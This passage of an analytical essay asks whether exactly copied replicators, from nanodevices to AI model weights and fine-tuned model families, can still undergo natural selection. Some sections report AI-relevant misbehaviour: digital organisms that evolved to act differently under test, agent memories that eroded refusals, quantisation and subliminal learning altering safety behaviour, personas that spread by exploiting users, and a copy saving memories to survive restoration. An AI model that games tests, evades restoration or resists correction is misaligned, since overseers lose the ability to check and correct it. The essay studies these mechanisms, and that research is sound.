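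Living cells repair their DNA well but have no equivalent of the final check. *The Selfish Machine* puts the raw error rate of DNA copying at one base in 100,000. Proofreading and repair lower this to at most 10⁻¹⁰ per base pair per replication in cells like ours, according to a review that Boudry and Friederich quote. For bacteria, the National Research Council's *Build a Synthetic Self-Replicator* (2005) gives one error in 10⁹. Yudkowsky's figure in *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices* is higher, at 10⁻⁸ per base, but he counts per generation, not per replication. Many rounds of cell division separate a parent's conception from a child's, and a hundred rounds at 10⁻¹⁰ would add up to 10⁻⁸.

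The human genome has about three billion bases, so at Yudkowsky's rate each parent passes on about 30 new mutations. The terabyte file holds more than a thousand times as much information and averages 0.008 errors per copy before any hash check. When a cell repairs a copying error, it compares the new strand of DNA with the old one. If the error survives until the next round of copying, one daughter cell gets two matching strands that both contain it, and that cell has no separate record of the original base.

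### Scrambling the blueprint

People who worried about nanodevices wanted more than a low error rate. Ian (1992), in *Evolution and nanotech*, asked the newsgroup sci.nanotech to imagine a nanomachine that sits in a bath of plastic, making telephones and replacing its worn-out neighbours. A cosmic ray damages the part of its program that regulates reproduction. The mutant does nothing but copy itself, and its descendants soon displace the useful machines. Burning the contents of the tank would solve the problem, but that wouldn't be possible if the machines were inside a patient. The moderator replied that this was a frequent question, that people knew enough about mutation to build both machines that evolve and machines that don't, and that building the evolving kind would be considered antisocial.

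By then the newsgroup already had a specific proposal. In 1991, Schneider quoted a contributor who had urged designers to encrypt their replicators' genes and had credited the idea to Ralph Merkle, a cryptographer who had turned to nanotechnology. Merkle later attended the February 1999 workshop in Monterey, California, that led to the safety guidelines Yudkowsky's post refers to. They were issued by the Foresight Institute, which promotes nanotechnology. The 2000 version recommends that any self-replicating device carrying a full description of its own manufacture should "encrypt it such that any replication error will randomize its blueprint". In the 2004 version, the institute made the purpose explicit: self-replicating machines, if built at all, should be incapable of evolutionary change.

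An error-correcting code makes a slightly damaged file decode to the correct message, while this kind of encryption makes it decode to nonsense. A device can use both, first repairing the errors it can and then decrypting the result. If any error remains, the decrypted blueprint is unusable, so the device cannot build a mutant from it.

Scrambling the instructions would prevent evolution, not merely slow it down, because selection needs small changes to the instructions that lead from one workable design to another, and scrambling almost never allows them. Drexler had argued that machines are poor material for evolution because a change to one part usually requires matching changes to others. The Foresight Institute's *Organic vs machine evolution*, a short comment on his paper, points out that evolution happens in the genome and not in the body, so the effect of changing the instructions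 is what matters. When the instructions are scrambled, a flipped bit replaces the blueprint with a random string. If a working device needs even 1,000 particular bits to be right, a random string has them with probability 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰.

Designers can also build self-replicating machines that withstand some mutations. The mathematician John von Neumann, who worked out the logic of such machines in the 1940s and 1950s, wanted them to be able to become more complicated over the generations. Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, explain that he therefore gave his design this tolerance for mutations. They recommend simpler machines without it.

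### Which kinds of encryption would work

Most everyday encryption lacks the property that the guideline asks for. The standard cipher, AES, scrambles only 128 bits at a time, so encrypting a longer message requires a rule, called a mode of operation, for applying it repeatedly. In slides for a workshop on these modes, Mouha (2023) compared what happens during decryption when one bit of the encrypted text has flipped.

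In the CTR and OFB modes, the cipher produces a stream of random-looking bits and combines them with the message one by one, so a flipped bit in the encrypted text flips only the same bit of the message. A nanodevice's blueprint encrypted this way would mutate exactly as it would without encryption. In ECB and XTS, an error scrambles the 128-bit block in which it falls, while in CBC it scrambles that block and flips one bit of the next. NIST, the US standards agency, describes CBC, OFB and CTR as malleable, meaning that changes to the encrypted text can produce predictable changes in the message.

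Scrambling one block may be enough to produce the dangerous mutant in the earlier example, which had lost the circuit that switches replication off. If a flipped bit turns 128 bits of that circuit's instructions into noise and leaves the rest of the blueprint readable, the encryption has helped produce the machine it was supposed to prevent.

*All-or-Nothing Encryption and the Package Transform* (Rivest, 1997) describes a method that does scramble everything. Rivest designed it to slow down attackers who test every possible key, by making them decrypt every block before they can read any. The package transform disguises each block of the message with a random key, then adds a final block that combines the key with a value calculated from all the disguised blocks. The reader has to recalculate that value to recover the key, so if one bit has changed anywhere, the key comes out wrong and the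 whole message decodes to noise.

| How the device stores its blueprint | What one flipped bit damages |
|---|---|
| No encryption | That bit |
| AES in CTR or OFB mode | That bit |
| AES in ECB or XTS mode | One block of 128 bits |
| AES in CBC mode | One block, and one bit of the next |
| Package transform | The whole blueprint |

*Module AllOrNothing*, a piece of software documentation, points out that the transform is not really encryption, because anyone who has all the blocks can extract the key. Scrambling can still protect a nanodevice's blueprint against accidents, since that doesn't require secrecy and the device has to be able to read the blueprint itself. The Foresight guidelines also recommend encryption to discourage piracy, which would require a secret key.

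### Whether a plain check would be enough

A commenter on the 2007 post asked why nanodevices would need full encryption, with the work of decrypting, when a simple checksum or a fast hash could detect accidental changes. The earlier figures support this objection. Even a 32-bit checksum misses only about one random alteration in four billion, so of the eight million altered files in a billion copies, the expected number that go undetected is about 0.002.

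Another commenter answered that the check can break. A device whose integrity check is disabled by a mutation may keep working and reproducing, and nothing will stop later mutations in its descendants. If a mutation disables the decryption routine, however, the device cannot read its instructions and builds nothing. The first commenter had assumed that a parent known to be correct would check its child, but agreed that an error arising in the parent after its assembly would make the check a single point of vulnerability.

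The advantage of scrambling is that a device gains nothing by skipping the unscrambling step. A designer can give a checksum some of the same advantage by making construction depend on it. Freitas and Merkle describe a checksum that works as an activation key. If the value is wrong, construction halts, or the device marks itself for disposal or destroys itself. A damaged device might still bypass this separate test, but it cannot build a copy without the unscrambled blueprint.

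A later forum thread, *Keeping self-replicating nanobots in check*, proposed that nanobots should never copy their own instructions but download them from a larger "master" nanobot, which would get its copy from a still larger one. A mutant could pass its error to the level below but could not make more machines of its own level. One reader objected that this only moves the problem up a level, since the controllers might mutate. Another argued that error checking alone would probably be enough, estimating that error-correcting memory has an error rate nine orders of magnitude below that of human DNA. This reader added that a mutation cannot simply switch the correction off, because the memory module always converts raw bits into corrected ones. The original poster came to agree.

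The author also suggested making the meaning of each byte depend on a checksum of all the bytes before it, so that one error would garble everything after it. This would nearly meet the guideline, but an error near the end would leave most of the blueprint readable.

Designers could also leave the blueprint out of the device. Jacobstein (2006), in *Foresight Guidelines for Responsible Nanotechnology Development*, describes a "broadcast architecture", in which a transmitter sends encrypted manufacturing instructions to machines that have none on board. These machines have no instructions to copy, so they cannot pass mistakes in them to their offspring, but they might still pass on faults in their physical parts.

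### Mistakes outside the instructions

Yudkowsky called such a fault a prion, after the misfolded proteins that make other proteins misfold in the same way. In his example, a robot arm fails to grab one carbon atom while building another arm. The missing atom makes the new arm fail in the same way when it builds the next one, and the fault passes to each later arm even though every device has a perfect copy of the instructions. He had raised the possibility before 2007. Freitas and Merkle quote him asking about a defect in a lever arm that reappears in every lever arm made with its help. They also quote Chris Phoenix, another writer on nanotechnology, on what Phoenix called "physical mutation".

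Assembly errors might not be rare. Freitas and Merkle describe a minimal assembler that Drexler designed in 1992, with about 20 million atoms and an error rate that could be as high as one in 10⁸ manufacturing operations. If placing each atom takes one operation, that is an average of 0.2 errors per device, so almost one device in five would contain a misplaced atom. At the rate of one in 10¹⁵ that Drexler expected of mature systems, one device in 50 million would. Most of these errors would do nothing or break the device. An error would be a prion only if it caused the same error in the next device, and it would spread by selection only if it also made the device reproduce faster.

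Yudkowsky doubted that such errors would have much to do with reproduction. In his example, an ordinary nanodevice copies itself every 1,000 seconds, while one with a beneficial prion needs one atom fewer and copies itself every 999.99999 seconds. He concluded that reproduction would vary very little and that there would therefore be very little covariance, but he did not work out how long the faster type would take to spread.

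If nothing limits growth, both populations double each time their members copy themselves. After t seconds the ordinary devices have multiplied by 2^(t/1000) and the faster ones by 2^(t/999.99999). Write n for the number of ordinary generations, t/1000. The faster type is ahead by one part in 10⁸, so its numbers relative to the ordinary type have grown by a factor of

2^(n × 10⁻⁸) = e^(0.693 × n × 10⁻⁸)

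This factor reaches e, or about 2.7, when n = 10⁸/0.693, which is about 1.4 × 10⁸ generations. At 1,000 seconds each, that takes roughly 4,600 years. If the prion began in one device in a million, it would need about 14 times as long, or about 63,000 years, to reach half the population. These estimates assume that the devices always reproduce at full speed.

The wait is so long because Yudkowsky chose such a small advantage. If a prion saved one per cent of the copying time, the faster type would gain on the others by a factor of e about every 40 hours, and could go from one in a million to half the population in about three and a half weeks. His example shows only that a prion of the most obvious kind, one missing atom, would be harmless for a very long time. A heritable defect that jammed the circuit for stopping replication would have an enormous advantage, and encrypting the blueprint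 would not prevent such a defect. But prions are a poor basis for cumulative selection, because a complex adaptation would need a long series of self-reproducing defects, and there may be only a few.

So a designer has to examine the machinery as well as the instructions. In a passage that Freitas and Merkle quote, Yudkowsky asks whether anyone has audited the replicator's design to make sure no probable mutation leads to another workable design. Freitas and Merkle expect deliberately designed machines to do better on such an audit than living things, which evolved through the kind of small changes that random errors produce.

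### Whether protection is a handicap

One commenter under the 2007 post doubted that anybody would keep building replicators with encrypted genomes. Such a device has to keep decrypting its genome, and it cannot adapt when its surroundings change or something attacks it. The commenter thought these disadvantages would eventually lead people to build replicators that evolve, and noted that today's bacteria have no such constraint and mostly cause no trouble.

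The arithmetic of the prion example applies here too. If decryption made copying one per cent slower, the ratio of protected devices to unprotected ones would fall by a factor of e about every 40 hours. This disadvantage is about a million times as large as the advantage Yudkowsky gave his prion. Where the two kinds compete freely for the same material, even protection that slows copying only slightly could make the protected devices die out.

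But people would have to build the unprotected rivals. Selection cannot remove the encryption from a device by small steps, because a device that stops decrypting stops working. The objection therefore describes how selection might proceed if people chose to build both kinds of device. It doesn't show that a population of only protected devices would lose its protection.

A second commenter replied that the handicap is worth accepting for everyone's sake. Bacteria carry burdensome adaptations because so many things can kill them. If all nanodevices are fragile from the start, there need not be an arms race in which replicators devote most of their resources to defending themselves against each other. This reply works only if nearly everyone complies, since a single builder of unprotected devices could start the race. The first commenter doubted that people would take such care, noting that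 they had put up with computer viruses for about 30 years without bothering to reduce them to very low levels.

That commenter expected other safeguards to be more practical. A manufacturer could keep releasing new devices in large numbers to displace mutants, much as fresh microbes constantly arriving in the gut help flush out older mutant varieties. It could also give each release a toxin and resistance to it, so that every new version killed off the earlier ones. These methods allow mutation but limit how long any mutant line can last, and they need a manufacturer to keep supplying replacements.

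### Computer viruses, Tierra and Avida

Nobody can test these ideas on nanodevices, but self-copying programs have existed for decades. Computer viruses compete for machines to infect, and some spread far better than others. *The Selfish Machine* calls most of them a marginal case of natural selection, because they reproduce at different rates but have no source of mutation. Storage and networks copy them almost perfectly, and a random change to ordinary machine code is likely to break it. New viruses come mainly from people who write or modify them.

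As a commenter under the 2007 post explained, some viruses encrypt themselves to hide from antivirus software, and they typically decrypt themselves and then change their own code. Encryption therefore prevents evolution only when the designer uses it for that purpose. The variation in these viruses still comes from a mechanism their author built in, not from copying accidents.

Researchers who want programs to evolve have to supply the mutations. In Tierra, which the ecologist Thomas Ray built around 1990, a program of 80 instructions copied itself inside a simulated computer while the system flipped bits at random. Ray also designed the instruction language so that programs often still ran after random changes. Parasites soon appeared, which were much shorter programs that reproduced using their neighbours' copying code. *More Recent Developments*, a survey of self-replicating machines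 since the 1960s, has a separate class for "evo-replicators".

The Avida system, which a group at Caltech and Michigan State University developed from the 1990s on, produced clearer evidence on complex adaptations. Its organisms are strings of commands, and each time one copies itself there is a small chance that a command will change. According to Discover's *Testing Darwin* (2005), the researchers tested whether selection could produce an operation called "equals", which compares two binary numbers bit by bit. The shortest program for it that the laboratory's director, Charles Ofria, could write was 19 lines long, and random mutation alone had about one chance in 10²⁷ of producing it. The researchers rewarded organisms that performed simpler operations by letting them copy themselves faster, with bigger rewards for harder operations. After 16,000 generations, organisms in 23 of 50 runs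 could perform "equals". When they removed the rewards for simpler operations, no run produced it.

Avida's digital organisms evolved a complex new ability, so being digital does not exempt a replicator from evolution. They evolved it because the researchers had arranged for heritable errors, useful intermediate steps and thousands of generations.

Ofria also tried to stop adaptation while leaving the mutations in place. He ran each mutant through a test and killed it if its mutation was beneficial, but the organisms kept adapting. He eventually found that they had evolved to stop processing when they encountered the particular numbers he used in the test, so it registered no improvement. The rest of the time, they copied themselves faster than their ancestors had. The test measured behaviour, so selection favoured any mutant that behaved differently under test. A hash check can't be evaded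 this way, because it compares the file with the original without running the program.

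## What an exact copy of a mind keeps fixed

Copied model weights are the nearest existing thing to the exactly copied minds in Yudkowsky's argument. Two weights files with the same hash contain the same numbers in the same order. A language model uses these numbers and the text it has received so far to calculate a probability for each possible next token (a word or part of a word). With perfect arithmetic, two verified copies given the same text would produce the same probabilities. Copies in use can still behave differently because of rounding, chance and differences in what they have been given to read, but these differences matter to natural selection only if they are passed on to the next copy.

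| Source of difference | Where the difference resides | How it can reach the next copy |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice of tokens | In the text produced | Only if somebody keeps the text |
| Hardware, server software, number of simultaneous requests | In the machine's set-up | Not through the weights file |
| Quantisation | In the weights | With the quantised file |
| System prompt (the operator's standing instructions) and tools | In separate files | Only with those files |
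| Stored memory of earlier tasks | In separate files | Only with those files |
| Outputs used as training data | In another model's weights | With the newly trained model |

### Differences that end with the run

A chat model usually picks its next token at random, favouring the likelier ones, so even a single copy will answer the same question in different ways. Operators can remove this randomness by setting a parameter called temperature to zero, which makes the model always pick the most probable token. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 article from the AI company Thinking Machines, reports a test that gave a large model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. The model produced 80 different texts. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as Queens, New York, and eight gave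 it as New York City.

The cause was rounding. A computer that adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰ gets 0, because it rounds the 0.1 away, but if it cancels the two large numbers first, it gets 0.1. Servers process several users' requests in a batch, and the size of the batch affects the order of the additions. When the researchers made the order independent of batch size, all 1,000 texts came out identical. In a separate speed test, the repeatable method took 42 seconds for work that normally took 26.

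Rounding matters most when a model reasons at length, because one different token can change everything after it. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, ran four models at temperature zero on 12 combinations of processor type, number of processors and batch size. Across the 12 set-ups, one reasoning model's accuracy on competition mathematics problems had a standard deviation of about nine percentage points with a common 16-bit number format and zero with 32-bit arithmetic.

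The weights file stores none of this, so the next copy does not inherit it. If two models with the same weights take an examination and only one passes, copies of the two will be equally good. The set-up affects a model's performance without changing its weights, just as the poor soil in the lawn example stunted some dandelions without affecting their seeds.

### Quantised copies

Quantisation changes the numbers in the file, so every copy of a quantised file inherits the change. Blagojevich and Sunderland (2026), in *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison*, compared its effects with those of the set-up. They used two models that choose answers from a fixed list, and counted how many of 2,400 answers changed when they altered one thing.

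| What changed | Smaller model (9 billion weights) | Larger model (27 billion weights) |
|---|---|---|
| Restart of the llama.cpp server, original file | 0 | 0 |
| Restart of the vLLM server, original file | 0 | 4 |
| Restart of the vLLM server, 8-bit file | 5 | 0 |
| Restart of the vLLM server, 4-bit file | 20 | 22 |
| Different server software | 6 to 8 | 13 to 16 |
| Batch size | 8 | 15 |
| Quantisation to 8 bits | 21 to 51 | 25 to 39 |
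| Quantisation to 4 bits | 139 | 84 to 136 |

One of the restarts changed almost one answer in a hundred, even though they all used the same file and settings. Quantising to 4 bits changed several times as many answers as any difference in set-up. Average accuracy would have hidden most of these changes. On a larger set of 31,275 questions, one 4-bit version of the larger model got only six fewer right than the original, because 436 answers got worse and 430 got better. *Investigating Social Bias Changes in Quantized Language Models* (2026) reports that answers flip more often when the model was unsure to begin with, which explains part of the pattern.

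Some of the inherited changes affect safety. Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, compared three small chat models with their 4-bit versions. On 400 prompts written to trick a model into complying, the original Llama model complied with 45.0 per cent and its 4-bit version with 34.8 per cent. The 4-bit version also refused more harmless requests written in the same style, so it was not better at judging danger. In a second test, Kaya forced the first eight tokens of a compliant reply and measured how often the model continued into harmful content. For a Qwen model, the rate rose from 18.0 per cent in the original to 24.2 per cent in the 4-bit version, according to an AI judge, and human labels gave a larger increase. The third model showed no significant change in either test.

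Kaya then asked whether any disturbance of the same size would have done this. Shuffled or random errors shifted the models' behaviour by up to several points in either direction, but the shifts averaged close to zero. Reversing the sign of the real rounding error reversed the estimated shift, and an error half as large still made Llama comply 5.8 points less often. The shifts therefore came from the particular pattern of rounding. Simple rounding gives the same result every time, so a thousand people who quantise one model with the same program will all produce copies of the same new type. Different programs will produce different types. One popular 4-bit format changed neither Llama's behaviour nor Qwen's.

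In Price's equation, the change made by quantising a model belongs to the transmission term. A hash check would detect this change immediately but would not prevent it, because people quantise models on purpose to save memory.

### Memory, prompts and training data

A model's weights normally stay fixed while people use it, so whatever it learns from a task has to be stored as text outside the weights file. An agent, meaning a model that acts through software tools, may keep notes on earlier tasks and read them before starting a new one. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) gave a coding agent three rounds of software-repair tasks, and it noted strategies for later use. Before these tasks, it refused 99.4 per cent of the harmful requests in a standard test. With the same weights but with its notes available, it refused 54.4 per cent, and the share of harmful requests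 that succeeded rose from 0.6 to 20.6 per cent.

Copying the notes along with the weights would pass on the altered behaviour without any copying mistake, whereas copying only the weights would restore the agent that refused nearly everything. The notes don't have to contain anything harmful to make an agent less safe. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) reports more unsafe behaviour in a simulated household from agents that looked up seven or nine past experiences than from those that looked up one or three, although each experience was benign by itself.

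Memory can also undergo selection while the weights stay the same. According to *TAME* (2026), most systems with such memory judge experience by task success alone, which favours shortcuts that happened to score well. Shao and colleagues describe a medical agent that relied on past cases and offered a user who had been shot only reassurance and advice to breathe deeply. *TAME* proposes screening memories for trustworthiness as well as task success, and reports that this reduces the loss of safety without reducing performance. Agents can also pass on tools. In Shao and colleagues' tests, agents built on leading models created and reused tools with possible security flaws in more than 76 per cent of cases.

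Prompts can carry behaviour between models that share no weights. In 2025 some chatbot users formed close relationships with recurring characters that became known as Spiral Personas. *The Rise of Parasitic AI* traces almost all of them to ChatGPT and describes "seeds", short prompts designed to bring out more such personas. CivAI's *Parasitic AI* also describes "spores", collections of information that let a user re-create a particular persona, for instance when moving from GPT-4o to Claude. In these cases people copy the text, and the model is only the environment in which it takes effect. A forum discussion, *persona parasitology*, adds that a persona's intentions need not match what makes it spread. For example, a persona that sincerely wants peaceful coexistence could belong to a pattern that spreads by exploiting its users.

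Subliminal learning, which works through training data, is a less obvious channel. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes the basic experiment. Researchers prompt a "teacher" model to be obsessed with cats and have it continue lists of numbers. They then train a "student" model on the numbers, and the student sometimes acquires the obsession even though the lists contain no reference to cats.

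The effect is strongest between copies. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) ran the experiment many times with small research models. When teacher and student started as copies of the same model, 97 per cent of the students gave the teacher's favourite animal a higher probability than any student in the control group. Among those students, the median rise was 35 percentage points. When the two models had different starting weights and had seen their original training data in a different order, 19 per cent of students exceeded every control student, with a median rise of 0.8 percentage points.

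The LoRA paper attributes the effect to LoRA, a method of fine-tuning that trains small additions to a model instead of all its weights. But Tang and colleagues also produced it by training all the weights. A student trained this way is a fine-tuned descendant and no longer an exact copy, but it inherits the trait most easily if it began as one. Exact copying can therefore make inheritance through training work better.

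Chance differences can become heritable through any of these channels. The eight texts that gave Feynman's birthplace as New York City would have no effect on later copies if nobody kept them. But if an agent saved one of them to memory and passed the memory on, exact copying would carry the result of a rounding difference to its successors.

### Error correction applied to goals

The Alignment Forum commenters base their case for low-overhead error correction mainly on goals. An agent judges a plan by how well it serves the agent's goal, and a descendant with a different goal will usually serve the original goal less well. Almost any agent, whatever its goal, therefore has a reason to prevent such descendants, and it never has to lose more to mutation than the roughly 0.001 per cent it would give up for error correction.

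The first superintelligences would also have a reason to stop anybody from building rivals. If they succeeded, the number of distinct goals among them could never exceed the number of superintelligences people had already built. Even if there were trillions of copies, selection would act on only a few types, and no new ones would appear.

One commenter objected that codes prevent accidental changes but do not keep an agent's goals stable as its ability to reason changes. For example, an AI built to protect people might become clever enough to notice that its concept of a person leaves some cases undecided, and two copies might decide those cases differently. The reply was that such changes would be nothing like random mutation. An agent would accept a small change in its goals only in return for a large gain in intelligence, so it would make few such upgrades, possibly none, and would make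 them before spreading to other stars.

Exact copies of an AI can still come to have different goals if they upgrade themselves separately. Suppose an AI goes through ten upgrades, each with a 1 per cent chance of altering its goal. The chance of at least one alteration is about 9.6 per cent. If the AI completes the upgrades before founding a thousand colonies, all the colonies will have the same goal, whether or not it is the original one, so selection will have no variation in goals to act on. If each colony goes through the same ten upgrades separately, about 96 of them can be expected to end up with altered goals, probably not all the same, and selection can act on those differences.

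Metzger pointed out that copies can vary even without upgrades, because copies that start out the same will have different experiences. A few rounds of experience changed the coding agent's behaviour more than 4-bit rounding changed any of Kaya's models, which supports his point. But experience adds to heritable variation only if the next copy receives it. A superintelligence could start every new copy from the original file, but each copy would then have to relearn everything. It could instead pool all experience and give every copy the same memory, but one harmful memory could then affect every copy. Leitl raised a similar objection in 1998 to a civilisation of identical minds.

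### Ellen's argument that correction must fail

Remmelt Ellen, who writes about the limits of controlling AI, argues that no amount of error correction would be enough to prevent natural selection. *Deconfusing ‘AI’ and ‘evolution’* makes this argument about "fully autonomous AI", meaning a system that keeps learning and maintains its own hardware without human help. Ellen regards such a system as a population of parts that wear out and have to be replaced by parts that other parts make. The parts differ slightly in their software and physical structure, and a variant that helps to keep itself maintained or copied will become more common. Ellen counts both the software and the physical configurations as code.

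Ellen accepts that an AI can easily correct a flipped bit by comparing it with a stored copy. Mistakes in what a program does are harder to define because they depend on context. The word "kill" in a program's output might be a mistake, or it might be part of the film title *Kill Bill*. Learning makes this harder, because no stored copy can show what a system should look like after it has learned something new. The system's weights might also contain a harmful behaviour that appears only in response to a rare trigger, and Ellen holds that finding every such trigger would take an impossible amount of computation.

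The AI would need a controller that observes the world, models it, predicts what the changing code will do, compares the prediction with its goals and makes corrections. Remmelt Ellen (2025), in *Some mistakes in thinking about AGI evolution and control*, argues that this controller is always at a disadvantage because it works through digital calculation alone, whereas selection works through every physical effect the parts have on one another and their surroundings. The controller can also develop faults, so it needs a corrector, which needs a corrector of its own, and so on without end. Ellen expects selection to favour conditions that suit machines and kill people, and estimates that humans would be extinct within hundreds of years at most.

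One reader replied that the regress could end with a controller that never changes. Redundant copies would keep its intelligence and goals fixed, and it would direct other machines that could adapt but had no autonomy. Ellen partly anticipated this reply in the essay, arguing that reliable constraints limit a system's ability to adapt, perhaps so much that it would never become fully autonomous. The reader asked where that limit lies, since the trade-off might be too mild to matter.

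Another reader thought Ellen had made a good case that, over a very long time, a very large system would come to consist of AIs optimised for spreading themselves. But the reader expected selection to be so weak, and superintelligences so good at minimising errors, that the effect might not be measurable before the Sun dies. Ellen answered that machines can copy code in milliseconds and reproduce hardware in weeks, and that selection could reuse abilities the AI already had. When asked about actual rates, Ellen said that calculating them was "above my paygrade".

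In a separate exchange, a critic argued that failure cannot be inevitable in general, because whether an intelligent system can manage its own changes depends on the system and its world. As an example of lasting restraint, the critic cited the refusal of most Hindus to eat cows. Ellen replied that Hinduism is only about 4,000 years old, and that virtually every machine, not just most, would have to show such restraint. Another person suggested an AI that would suppress replicators as an immune system does, so that only its goal of suppressing them would have to be copied faithfully. That person conceded that a replicator would have to win only once, but thought that enough oversight might stop replicators before they got started.

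### A file and a goal

Ellen has good reasons for thinking that a controller cannot predict and correct everything a learning system does. But a change that escapes correction may still die out with the part in which it arose, or have no effect on copying. Ellen argues that anyone who denies that such an AI would evolve must assume that none of quadrillions of variants ever has the slightest advantage, but only someone who claims that selection will be exactly zero needs that assumption. Yudkowsky asked Metzger how much selection there would be, and Ellen's argument does not answer that question. The Sun's remaining five billion years are about ten million times as long as Ellen's few hundred years, and nobody in the discussion calculated a rate that could decide between them.

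The argument that error correction takes few resources also has a gap, because error-correcting codes protect files and the conclusion is about goals. The coding agent's file stayed the same while its refusal rate fell by almost half. Kaya's 8-bit versions had slightly different weights throughout and worded most of their replies differently, but showed no significant change in how often they complied. Identical files are therefore neither sufficient nor necessary for identical behaviour. A machine can compare two files without understanding them, but nobody has a comparable check for goals. The alternative is to test behaviour, and the digital organisms in Avida evolved to get past a test of that kind.

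An agent could make the argument about files apply to its goals by freezing its weights and erasing its memory after each task. Error correction would then take as few resources as the commenters suppose, but the agent would give up everything it might have learned, which could be a far greater loss than 0.001 per cent of its resources.

A less drastic policy would let copies learn but restore each one from a verified file, say once a month. Changes would still arise, but if nothing survived the restoration, selection would have only a month to accumulate them. Restoration also resolves the regress for the part of the system that the file covers, because a simple, unchanging program can compare files without judging what the copy has become. It would not remove notes that a copy had stored elsewhere, tools it had given to others or machines it had built. A copy that expected to be restored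 could first save its memories and leave them for its successor to find, much as users have done for their personas with spores.

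## Inheritance and variation in fine-tuned model families

People who download an open AI model get an exact copy, but they often then fine-tune it, quantise it or merge its weights with another model's. Many publish the result for others to change again. These model families are therefore a test of the premise that accurate copying leaves almost no heritable variation, in a setting where nobody is trying to keep later copies the same.

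### Family trees on Hugging Face

Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, collected the public records of 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models and datasets. A record lists details such as the model's licence, task and languages, and may include a tag naming the model it came from. The researchers used these tags to build family trees in which each link is a fine-tune, a quantisation, a merge or an adapter (a small file of LoRA additions). One tree begins with IBM's Granite 3.1 language model, which had 146 descendants over five generations. Five of its 18 children were fine-tunes and the rest were quantised copies. Only two of the children, both fine-tunes, had children of their own.

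To measure resemblance, the researchers kept only the fine-tunes, because quantised copies and adapters seldom have descendants and a merge has more than one parent. They counted the terms in each model's record, gave rare terms more weight than common ones, and compared the resulting lists of numbers by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists are proportional and 0 when they have no terms in common. Two other measures, and a comparison of the models' descriptive pages, gave broadly similar results.

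Models in the same family resembled each other much more than random pairs did. But siblings usually resembled each other more than they resembled their parent, which random copying errors alone would not produce. Suppose a trait is a single number, and each child differs from its parent by a shift d, which all the children share, plus its own random error with standard deviation s. The average squared difference is then d² + s² between parent and child, and 2s² between siblings, because the shared shift cancels out. If there were only random errors, d would be zero, and siblings would differ more from each other than from their parent. They differ less from each other only if d is larger than s, so fine-tunes must depart from their parents mostly in the same direction. Laufer and colleagues accordingly describe the mutations as fast and directed.

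Among 320,065 parent–child pairs with recorded licences, the child's licence differed from the parent's in 14.98 per cent. The researchers looked for the single ordering of the 20 most common licences that best fit the direction of these changes. The best ordering matched the prevailing direction for 132 of 140 pairs of licences, or 94 per cent, and 84 per cent of the individual changes followed it. Licences tended to move from companies' own terms, such as those for the Gemma and Llama models, towards permissive ones such as Apache 2.0 and MIT. Some of these changes may break the parent's terms, since Gemma's licence requires anyone who passes on a derivative to pass on the agreement too.

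Tasks changed between parent and descendant in 23 per cent of pairs, and 95 per cent of those changes followed one ordering. Base models that listed many languages tended to have descendants that listed only a few, most often including English. Descendants' descriptive pages were about half as long as their parents', and the pages of about 30 per cent of derivative models contained a phrase such as "automatically generated".

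All these traits are entries in a record, which a developer or a software library can fill in without examining the model. A model doesn't get worse at Chinese when its developer lists only English, and a new licence doesn't change its answers. Siblings may look alike because the same fine-tuning software wrote the same tags for all of them. The study therefore shows wide variation in what developers declare, but it doesn't test whether weights or behaviour vary as much, or whether descendants inherit the differences.

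### How long a declared trait would last

Selection can build on a trait only while the trait persists. Suppose each child model has a 15 per cent chance of changing a given trait, regardless of earlier changes in its line. The share of lines with no change after n generations is then 0.85ⁿ, or 85, 72, 61, 52 and 44 per cent for the first five generations. At the 23 per cent rate for tasks, only 27 per cent of lines would be unchanged after five generations. The deepest Hugging Face trees have nearly 40 generations, and at the 15 per cent rate for licences, about one line in 670 would still be unchanged at that depth.

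Genes stay unchanged far longer. Yudkowsky gave the human mutation rate as one per 100 million bases in each generation. At that rate, a gene of 1,000 bases would change within five generations in only about one line of descent in 20,000.

The figure of 44 per cent assumes that every generation has the same chance of changing, regardless of earlier changes, which the licence results contradict. A licence that is already permissive can't become much more so, so the chance of a change depends on the changes before it. Families probably also differ in how likely they are to change. If 30 per cent of lines had an even chance of changing in each generation and the other 70 per cent never changed, 15 per cent would again change in the first generation. But after five generations about 71 per cent of lines would be unchanged, because most of the lines that could change would do so early. Any such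 mixture with the same average rate at the start gives a figure higher than 44 per cent.

The pairs are not independent observations either. A developer who uploads 100 fine-tunes with the same settings has made one decision about the licence, but it appears in the data 100 times. Estimating persistence properly would mean following whole lineages from one generation to the next.

### What descendants keep in their weights

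A hash can identify an exact copy, but it cannot show that two different files are related. Parentage tags are an unreliable substitute. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) cites earlier research that found that more than 60 per cent of models on Hugging Face have no documented parent. The paper presents a tool that compares weights sampled from the same positions in two models. In a test on 13 models whose publishers had documented their parentage, the tool ranked the right parent first among eight candidates every time. It also gave no false matches among 107 pairs of models from different families.

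One lightly fine-tuned descendant of Llama 2 had a cosine similarity of 0.9998 with its parent. For two lists of about the same overall size, that is a difference of √(2 × 0.0002), or 2 per cent of their size. The change was so small that the tool labelled the model a quantised copy. An actual 4-bit copy of a Mistral model scored 0.998 against its original, a difference of about 6 per cent. The same copy scored 0.003 against an unrelated model of the same shape.

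The same samples can reveal a mixture of parents. The maker of Monarch-7B had published its recipe, which merged three models in proportions of 36, 34 and 30 per cent. Bin Adil and Aamir estimated 37, 35 and 29 per cent from the weights alone.

Longer training slowly reduces the resemblance. In *Training Leaves Traces*, Thakur and Khoury (2026) multiply together the matrices that carry information into and out of each block of a network. They then remove a pattern that training gives to all such networks and compare what is left across models. Llama 2's chat version scored 0.995 against the original Llama 2, and Vicuna, another fine-tune, scored 0.996. CodeLlama, which had extensive further training, scored 0.336. Seven models that other groups trained from scratch with the same architecture all scored below 0.001.

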